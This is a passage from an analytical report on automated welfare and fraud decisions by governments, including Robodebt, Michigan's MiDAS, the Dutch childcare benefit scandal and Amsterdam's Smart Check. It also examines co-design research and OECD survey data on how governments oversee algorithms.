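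A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on Robodebt in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) sets out the commission's account of the checks that the department removed. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find this evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

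Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some of those who replied confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

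The government has since promised to cancel or refund these debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million in further compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Some of it is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

### Whether an official would have helped

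IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission found that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. There is a good case for this conclusion. An officer who contacted the employer in the example would have learned that the woman stopped work halfway through the year. Officers also had too little time to pursue hundreds of thousands of people at once.

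But in 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still used the tax figure to raise a debt if nobody replied. An official following that rule would have sent the woman the same bill for A$5,850. The department later hired large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but the averaging continued. Under the old system, officers had protected people because their job was to get better evidence before they raised a debt, so adding an official without that duty would have changed little.

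The authorities used another unlawful method, "income apportionment", in the same benefits system for much longer, from the early 1990s until 2020. When someone's payslips did not match the fortnights in which they reported their income, the authorities spread the pay over days that the payslips didn't cover, including days when the person hadn't worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) puts the total at more than 5.3 million debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people.

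The median debt was only A$330. In a sample, the department had charged 64% of people too much and 29% too little. The method relied on each person's own payslips, though software may have done much of the arithmetic, and it was in use for two decades before Robodebt took compliance officers out of the process. The department mistakenly believed the method was lawful, a belief that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, called "genuinely held". Caseworkers who have learned an unlawful method as normal practice have little reason to question it.

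### Lawyers, tribunals and a savings target

Robodebt's designers, by contrast, had a warning from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. The lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The government expected the budget package that included the proposal to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

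The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. The Ombudsman's 2017 report accepted that the system followed the law, and ministers later cited the report against their critics.

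Some claimants appealed and won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its rulings at that level, so other claimants could not find them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after two claimants had gone to the Federal Court and the government's own Solicitor-General had advised that the practice had no legal basis.

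Australia had several institutions that could have checked the Robodebt scheme as a whole, as supporters of automation recommend. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who found it disheartening that neither the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner nor the office that coordinates government legal services had presented "any hindrance" to the scheme. Outside bodies depend on what an agency tells them, and in this case officials concealed the most important facts.

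The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions, public access to the rules and algorithms behind them, and a clear way for people to seek a review. It also called for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when the benefits agency designs new programmes.

### Michigan's findings with and without staff

Michigan allows a more direct comparison, because its unemployment agency found people guilty of fraud both with and without an official's help. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began making these findings in October 2013. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that MiDAS could also impose penalties by itself until August 2015, and that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

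The most familiar figure, that 93% of the findings were wrong, comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state later reviewed all 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed against. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

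| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong. This may be partly because the software sent investigators different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't show how many errors they prevented. A 44% reversal rate is also far too high for accusations of fraud.

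Part of the explanation is that Michigan also averaged people's income. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and has no work for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, his pay is $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden $600 in every week that he claimed benefit. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with some staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), states that 72% of the reversals concerned this practice. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

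In most of the reversals in the full review, however, the agency had overpaid the claimant, who had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, and many of the people cleared of fraud still owed some money. Wage records can show that someone was overpaid, but not whether that person lied or misunderstood something. An official would have to ask the claimant, and even then might be unsure.

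Appeals did little to reveal the scale of the problem. They had settled 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The review then reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had challenged. State auditors had found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people. This is strong evidence against relying on complaints instead of routine review, at least where people don't understand the accusation or can't easily answer it.

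### Officials and the Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefit is separate from the child benefit, whose automated payments worked smoothly. Parents pay for private daycare and claim back part of the cost, depending on their income. The tax authority used a model to score applications for risk of inaccuracy. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

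The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that repayment demands sometimes reached six figures and that thousands of families fell into poverty or deeper into debt. The government resigned over the scandal.

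The model only selected files, which officials then examined by hand without being told why an application had a high score. An official who knows only that something is supposedly wrong with a file will probably look for faults, and many families' paperwork contains at least one.

The selection could also make the model look more accurate than it was. Suppose 10% of families have made a mistake in their paperwork, whatever their nationality. If officials check half of the foreign families and only 5% of the Dutch ones, they will find mistakes in 5% of all foreign families and 0.5% of all Dutch ones. Foreign families will seem ten times as likely to make mistakes, even if officials judge every file correctly.

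The authority and the courts interpreted the law in a way that made the consequences much worse. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs could lose the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €8,000, and the parent can document only €1,500 of the €2,000 she owes the nursery. She has proved 95% of the costs, so under a proportionate rule she would repay 5% of the benefit, or €400. Under the strict rule, she had to repay all €8,000. The highest administrative court upheld this approach for years before changing its position.

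A fairer model would have spread these demands among different families without reducing them, but a proportionate rule would have protected most families from ruin, even if the model had still singled out foreigners. Officials who felt bound by the strict rule could do neither, and politicians at the time wanted tough action against fraud. A later inquiry warned that this could happen again unless officials changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

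### Routine decisions in Sweden

Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies, which made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of these (82%) entirely by itself, and none of the decisions involved AI.

The auditors examined parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's permits. People received decisions faster, and administrative costs fell in all three areas, but the auditors could show that automation was the reason only for parental benefit. They also found some improvement in legal certainty, which roughly means that agencies apply the law correctly, predictably and equally. Every case went through the same automatic checks, and agencies used the same criteria to choose cases for an official to review. The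 auditors advised the transport agency to consider automating more of its work on learner's permits.

The auditors were less satisfied with what happened after a decision. The agencies did little to check whether fully automated decisions were correct, and their manual checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error were inadequate. Some decisions had no clear, readable record of how the software had reached them. The audit therefore supports the claim that automation made decisions quicker and more uniform, but not that they were accurate, because the agencies didn't know whether they were.

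A later audit found errors of a kind that such checks might catch. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income figure used to calculate sickness and parental benefits. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that old information leads to underpayment in about 40,000 cases a year. That is about 0.4% of the decisions, but it counts only one type of error. Many applicants confirm an earlier figure that is no longer correct, and the agency does only limited checks. An official who accepted the same figure unchecked would also have underpaid these families.

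The Swedish programmes also automated easier decisions. A learner's permit depends mostly on facts that an agency can look up, and an applicant who doesn't get one will notice. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority accused people of owing money or cheating, often on indirect evidence. Sweden's experience shows that a government can take officials out of routine decisions without a disaster, but not that software can safely decide who has committed fraud.

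### Separating the causes

Several things went wrong in each of the three failures:

| | Robodebt | Michigan | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Averaging broke the law | Federal officials disallowed averaging | A small fault could cost the whole benefit |
| Data | Annual pay, for a fortnightly benefit | Quarterly pay, and little evidence of intent | Nationality as a sign of risk |
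| Appeals | Corrected single debts only | Few people appealed | Courts long upheld the strict rule |
| Official absent | In most cases | In 64% of the findings reviewed | No |
| Political pressure | Savings target | Unclear | Demands for action on fraud |

All three cases involved a bad rule and unsuitable data, but not all of them removed officials from the decisions, so it is doubtful that replacing officials was the main cause in general. Replacing them still made Robodebt worse, because it let the department apply an unlawful rule to far more people, and it probably made Michigan's findings less accurate.

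Political pressure may lie behind several of the other causes. A department that has promised savings from recovered debts has a reason to use weak evidence and ignore a tribunal. An attentive caseworker or a better algorithm would not remove that pressure. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that recent Australian reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

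Inquiries are good at finding causes like these because they can obtain documents and question witnesses. In 2021, the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents. Claimants used them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government agreed to the larger settlement before any court had ruled on that claim.

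However, inquiries can't show how often automated systems fail, because governments usually open inquiries after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose inquiries examine ten disastrous automated systems and two disastrous manual ones. If the government runs 1,000 automated systems and 100 manual ones, the automated systems have the lower failure rate, at 1% compared with 2%. The 13 Swedish agencies alone had 112 automated decision-making processes, and an inquiry into one would reveal little about the other 111.

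Failures in manual offices may also be less likely to lead to an inquiry, because the errors of many officials are harder to recognise as one problem. Michigan's review provides a failure rate, but only for one type of decision in one system. To compare automated and manual decisions fairly, governments would have to recheck random samples of both, including in offices where nobody has complained.

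## Whether co-design changes what governments build

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes. But an agency can consult staff and still build the system it had already planned. Involvement is better judged by whether it changed a system's purpose, data, design or fate. It also matters who could have forced the change, because an agency that accepts one suggestion voluntarily can ignore the next.

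### From union agreements to workshops

Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed co-design in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers were changing factory and office work. In UTOPIA, one of the best-known projects, they worked with print workers on new tools for producing newspapers. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, stress that UTOPIA led to a legal agreement backed by unions independent of the employers. If a manager ignored the workers' designs, their union could take up the dispute. North American designers later adopted the workshops and prototypes, but largely without the unions.

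In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 papers about AI projects in which researchers had involved users or other affected people, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for example how the screen explains a result. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Likewise, only 8 let participants influence the model itself, for example which facts it uses or how high a score must be before it triggers action.

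Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences through methods such as interviews and surveys, 57 did so only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end. The interviewees blamed the limited participation on tight budgets, managers' targets and the pressure to publish quickly. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing.

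These were research projects in many fields, including health and education, so the figures don't show how often governments let people influence their systems. Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system, which partly explains the zero for ruling out AI. A project in which residents had talked an agency out of using AI would probably not have qualified. The low figures for purpose and model are harder to discount, because these teams had already recruited people and could have asked them about both.

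### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena think consultation changes so little because of how agencies record it. They draw on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify societies into categories that officials can administer. An agency that has to prove it consulted people will count meetings and attendance, and sort comments into themes it usually chose before meeting anyone. Officials can easily file a worry about data security under one of these themes, but an argument that the system should not exist fits none of them, so officials leave it out of the record and never have to answer it.

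Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, and think sincere officials fall into it as well as cynical ones. A law requiring consultation doesn't necessarily help, because an agency then has to document its compliance and may use the same categories to do so.

They looked for the trap in 22 documents about three American cases: eight on the Allegheny child protection tool, seven on facial recognition in Detroit, and seven on Oakland's rules for surveillance technology. In each document they noted who speaks, how the writer describes residents' contributions and officials' decisions, and where residents' views appear. They also looked for things residents had said elsewhere that officials had left out.

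Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and that it had held six meetings about the project. The participants named in an evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no affected family listed as a participant in any of the official documents. In separate research, families had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but the official documents don't mention it.

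Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017, without public input or a vote by the city council, and added the technology to a camera programme called Project Green Light. A coalition of civil rights groups fought it at council hearings. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using the technology on Black residents while largely white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty described a racial injustice and the council treated it as one preference to weigh against another.

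The following year, the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. The police can continue or expand surveillance without approval in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. The campaign changed the rules for later systems but did not stop the one it opposed.

Oakland went further. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council may approve a technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

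Pandey and Saxena think that Oakland partly escaped the trap for four reasons. The legal power to refuse a system existed before any consultation began. The commission was independent of the police. The city had to justify each system, so residents did not have to prove it was harmful. Finally, the city had to account for each system every year after approval. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give it documents it requested.

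The commission can only advise, so only the elected council can refuse a purchase. Pandey and Saxena don't name a purchase that Oakland rejected or changed because of the commission, and their evidence doesn't show how often anyone has forced a change.

Official documents can't show whether participation changed a design, either, because a developer might have dropped a variable after a conversation that nobody wrote down. Pandey and Saxena chose documents over interviews because they wanted to know what officials do with people's views after recording them. Even for this purpose, deciding what is missing from the documents takes judgement. The two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they agreed.

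Detroit is also a weak example of the trap. The account of the hearing comes from a local radio station, so it can't show what officials left out of their own minutes. And the opponents' demand did reach the council, which voted against it, so a fuller record would have made little difference to them.

### What homeless people and caseworkers noticed

Part of the case for co-design is that affected people know things that designers don't. Some officials in one American county thought that people without technical training could not say anything useful about the algorithm the county used to decide who should have priority for housing. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, tested this view with four county workers, five people from non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been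 homeless.

The county had housing for fewer than half of those who needed it. The algorithm used government records to estimate how likely a person was, if they stayed homeless for another year, to visit an emergency room more than four times, enter hospital for mental health care, or go to jail. It combined these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which decided the person's place on the waiting lists. The researchers explained the design in comic strips, partly because some participants had difficulty reading. For each stage, they asked what the participant would do, then revealed what the county had done.

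Participants found faults in the tool's purpose as well as its data. Several noticed that emergency visits, hospital stays and jail are expensive for public services, and suspected that the county was measuring costs to itself more than harm to homeless people. Some people go to an emergency room to get out of the cold. Others stop going because they have moved into a tent and are getting worse, so their score could fall as their need grows. Free clinics may leave no record, and someone hiding from a violent partner may give a false name.

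County workers also had trouble correcting the scores. If a score seemed wrong, they could run an older assessment based on a questionnaire, but one worker said "we're really not supposed to do that". They could also argue for the person individually, as one worker had to do for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3.

These criticisms are specific enough for a developer to investigate, for example by visiting people whose hospital records suddenly stop. Kuo and colleagues did not check them against data, so some may be mistaken. The participants also disagreed about race. Some thought the tool should take it into account because Black people face discrimination, while several homeless participants, including a Black participant, wanted the tool to ignore it. Designers would have had to choose between these views or find a compromise.

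The study is good evidence that local knowledge exists, but it was independent of the county and reports no change to the tool. Non-profit staff said they had been able to discuss the old questionnaire at least once a year and suggest new questions. The county held a few sessions before it introduced the algorithm, then stopped asking for input. Afterwards, some of the staff contacted the county themselves to try to improve the tool.

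### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Pandey and Saxena write that their theory would be wrong if co-design had given a community real control over even one public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. Amsterdam is a useful comparison because people on benefits advised the city before it used a new system, and the city let outsiders examine the results. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

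In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, yet more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped the software would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It used 15 facts, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Staff would still check each flag and make the final decision.

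In late 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It thought using an applicant's age was discriminatory. It also pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and thought processing people's personal data in this way to find those cases was disproportionate. The city reduced the number of variables and removed age, but continued with the project. The other organisations it consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had all approved.

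By this point, involvement had changed the system's data but not its purpose or whether it would go ahead. The legibility trap only partly explains why, because Amsterdam plainly described the demand to stop in its own account on openresearch.amsterdam. Officials could answer the complaint about age by deleting a variable, but accepting the main objection meant cancelling the project, which the Participation Council had no power to make them do.

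The city then tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version, which work out as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
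| Share flagged among people who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |

The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, which was about 30% higher for non-Dutch people. But a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. If one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, no useful model can make the groups equal on every row of this table, so someone has to decide which mistakes matter most. The city made that choice, though people who have been investigated are at least as well placed to make it as a data scientist.

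To correct the bias, the developers retrained the model, giving past cases different weights depending on the applicant's nationality. The gap in wrong flags between people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened on one measure. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

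In 2023 the city ran a pilot on almost 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

A gap of this size could be partly chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The city's evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated.

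Accounts of how well the model worked also conflict. The journalists report that it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city says it seemed to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

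In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city had spent an estimated €535,000 by the time it made this decision, which the Participation Council had asked for 20 months earlier.

The city says participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check, and notes that elected councillors shared many of the Participation Council's concerns. The earlier objections may well have made politicians more cautious. But the alderman acted after the pilot, and nothing suggests that he would have stopped a model that had passed its tests. Amsterdam is therefore not the counter-example that Pandey and Saxena were looking for, because benefit recipients influenced the design but the alderman had the authority to end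 the project and made that decision.

Stopping in 2022 would have saved some of the money and spared the applicants in the pilot, but it would not have made the old process fair. Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whose choices its own tests had found to be biased, and later postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the group had always thought the existing process was discriminatory.

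Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to concentrate on rising living costs, paperwork and officials' distrust of people on benefits. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who also opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That would have resembled the Canadian benefit finder. Amsterdam involved the Participation Council about two years after work on Smart Check began, when the city had already defined the problem as fraud and error. If recipients had helped to choose the problem, they might have asked for a completely different tool.

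The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The notice from Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check, so it is not evidence that the city was punishing the group for its advice. The city planned to consult organisations that represent people on benefits while it prepared a replacement.

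### Looking for hazards in a register

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. But it still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do. The pilot did not establish either claim, and a resident who read only the entry would not know this.

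De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied how much people could learn from such an entry and add to it. They chose Avola, software that applies welfare rules in another Dutch municipality and advises caseworkers on eligibility. Eight people took part: four municipal staff, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six joined workshops where they added missing institutions, complaint routes and questions to a large map of the system.

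The researchers then used a safety engineering method that traces how an accident can happen when the controls around a system fail. The municipality stresses in the register that a caseworker always decides. One participant pointed out that readers can't see the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and if they depart from the software's advice, they may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check.

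The team also read the municipality's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which the register mentions but doesn't publish. When asked how they measured errors, officials had written that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify. If staff also handle each complaint separately, nobody may notice that many have the same cause or ask the developer to fix it.

These are possible failures that De Troya and colleagues did not observe. No caseworkers or benefit claimants took part in the mapping, so it may have missed some practical problems. The exercise also took place after the municipality had started using Avola. It helped outsiders find good questions but gave them no new power to obtain answers.

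### Unions and AI in the French civil service

The nearest modern equivalent to the Scandinavian agreements may be in France, where unions are negotiating over how the whole civil service uses AI. The OECD reports that earlier talks with unions and staff representatives helped shape the government's commitments on introducing AI. It also finds that 26 of 36 member countries consult civil servants about AI in some way, but warns of "a disconnect between engagement and action".

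By September 2026, talks on a national framework agreement were in their last stage. The draft promised to keep people "at the centre" and to set up national and local bodies for continuing discussion, according to Banque des Territoires' *Le projet d'accord-cadre entend garantir une IA au service de l'humain* (2026). In *Intelligence artificielle dans la Fonction publique* (Grolier, 2026), Force ouvrière, one of the main unions, accepted that union pressure had made the government rewrite some passages and acknowledge several risks. But it objected that the draft contained no binding protection for jobs and did not really require tools to meet the needs of staff.

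At the end of November, four unions supported the agreement, but Force ouvrière was still withholding its signature while it waited for answers to its final demands. Lesueur (2026) reported in *Quel que soit le sujet, le gouvernement peine à finaliser des accords* that it was unclear whether the agreement would ever take effect.

The Justice Ministry has made more progress, signing its own agreement in July. The agreement creates a committee of union and management representatives to review the use of AI every three months. Two unions refused to sign, according to Lesueur's *Signature d'un accord-cadre sur l'utilisation de l'IA au Ministère de la Justice* (2026).

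The French government wants the unions' signatures, which gives them leverage that Amsterdam's Participation Council lacks, and they have used it to change the text. This leverage does not let them veto software. *L'IA en discussions à Bercy* (Kerhoas, 2026) reports that the economy ministry was already testing an AI assistant in June, while a union there was still asking for rules that would involve staff in such projects. So far the unions have influenced promises about AI in general. Whether they change a particular system will depend on what the new committees can demand.

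### UNDP's own projects

UNDP's work in Asia should be a good test of its advice, but the published descriptions leave out most of the information needed to judge it. Lokanathan and colleagues write that STRIVE, the village planning platform in Indonesia, brings out "community insights and behaviors". This could mean that villagers helped design the platform, or only that it collects their views. If it only collects their views, villagers might influence plans for a new road or clinic without influencing the software. Lokanathan and colleagues don't give an example of something villagers changed, or cite an independent evaluation.

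The team's other projects involve governments more clearly than residents. UNDP is helping to write a national AI strategy in Nepal and is working with unnamed "national stakeholders" in Sri Lanka. Neither description identifies anyone outside government who could alter or stop the work.

Some people at UNDP seem to recognise the problem. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, an organisation that promotes public involvement in decisions about data, spoke to UNDP's country offices in Europe and Central Asia. *UNDP - AI in Practice for Country Offices* (Davies) reproduces the main points of UNDP's summary, including that participation should influence real decisions and that many current exercises gather opinions without letting participants influence decisions about purpose and deployment. If UNDP published which decisions participants had changed in each of its projects, outsiders could see whether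 it meets this standard.

### Comparing systems built with and without co-design

None of these studies compares similar systems that agencies built with and without co-design, so it is hard to say whether co-design improves results, even where it clearly changed something. Amsterdam removed age from Smart Check on the Participation Council's advice, but nobody reported how the pilot would have gone with age included. Agencies that choose co-design may also be more careful in general, and their systems would then probably work better even without it.

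A stronger study could begin with 60 local benefits offices that all plan to build a tool for finding unclaimed benefits. Researchers would randomly assign 20 offices to have specialists design the tool alone, 20 to consult caseworkers and claimants, and 20 to share design decisions with them. After a year, the researchers would check random samples of households in every area and count how many eligible households each office had missed. Comparing the last two groups would show whether sharing decisions adds anything to consultation.

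The study would also have to count tools that never launched. Suppose that each group of 20 offices plans 20 tools, of which 8 would do more harm than good. Specialists launch them all, so 40% of their tools are harmful. In the offices that share decisions, participants stop 6 harmful tools and 6 useful ones. Only 2 of the remaining 8 are harmful, or 25%, but families in six areas have lost a tool that would have helped them. A comparison of launched tools alone would leave out both this loss and the harm avoided by stopping the six harmful ones.

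## How far governments have put the checks in place

An experiment with 60 benefits offices would require measuring what each tool did after its launch, which few governments say they do. In the survey behind the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, ten of 36 member countries reported studying the effects of individual uses of AI. Eighteen said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of likely savings or efficiency, so at least eight of them must rely on evidence other than such studies.

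### What 36 governments report

Every country in the survey has some rule, guideline or set of principles for AI in government. The specific checks that UNDP, the OECD and the UN's public administration experts recommend are much less common:

| Reported by the government | Countries (of 36) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A body that oversees AI or gives ethical advice | 30 | 83% |
| Involving people who use public services | 15 | 42% |
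| Risk assessment before use | 14 | 39% |
| Internal review committee | 12 | 33% |
| Audits after launch | 11 | 31% |
| Studies of the impact of individual uses | 10 | 28% |
| A channel for citizens' feedback or complaints | 8 | 22% |
| Open algorithm register | 6 | 17% |

The OECD's country tables show that a few governments have most of the checks. Australia, Chile, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland each reported risk assessments, review committees and audits. Seventeen countries reported none of the three, and 11 of them use AI in public services.

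The oversight bodies mostly give advice. They write guidelines or codes of conduct in 27 countries but enforce rules in only 16. Similarly, 27 governments have ethical guidelines for generative AI, while seven have a framework for dealing with misuse or errors. Officials may also use personal chatbot accounts without telling their employer, which a risk assessment or register would probably miss.

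Governments tend to involve people early, while plans are still general. Of the 33 countries with a strategy for AI in government, 30 involved academics in writing it, 29 involved established firms, and nine involved groups such as young people, women or indigenous communities. Service users would have more to say about a particular tool, but fewer than half of the governments involve them at all.

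### What a yes or no means

Governments answered the survey themselves, and their answers can overstate what is in place. Türkiye is among the 11 countries that reported having audits, but the OECD's example is a national strategy that "aims to establish" an auditing mechanism.

A "no" in the survey can also understate a country's oversight. Denmark reported none of the three checks because that question concerned controls inside the executive, but it reported elsewhere in the survey that its national audit office audits AI in government. The number of countries reporting impact studies also depends on the question. Ten countries reported studies of individual uses, according to the OECD's text (its country table lists nine), but 20 reported at least one kind of study when studies of a whole sector, the whole government or wider society are included.

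Even an accurate "yes" shows only that a check exists. Suppose a country requires risk assessments, and 100 of its systems have a serious fault. Agencies assess 60 of them, assessors notice the fault in 30 of those, and managers correct it in 20. The country could truthfully answer "yes", and so could a country whose managers corrected all 100.

Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

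The answers also describe the situation in 2023 and 2024, and some governments have acted since. Australia now requires impact assessments for certain uses of AI. Many governments told the OECD that they were preparing controls, some of them to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, so the governments preparing to comply with it have less reason to hurry.

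### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands reported all three checks, and its national auditors have examined individual systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the first large audit. The court developed the framework of requirements itself in 2021, in consultation with government organisations, because the government had none.

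Three of the nine systems passed. One matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, another checks whether benefit payments are in order, and the third helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive.

The police failed because they had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

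These are mostly failures of control, and they don't prove that the systems made wrong decisions. The police system may have been fair, but the police had no way of knowing. The court also chose a mix of simple and complex systems, so its result is not an estimate of how many Dutch government algorithms would fail.

Systems that involve officials more did not always do better, either. The driving test agency's system passed even though it makes some decisions automatically, while the police system failed even though it only makes forecasts. An official who received one of those forecasts could not have made up for the missing test, because this kind of bias shows up across many cases and seldom in a single one.

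In response to the audit, the junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, but the court found the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

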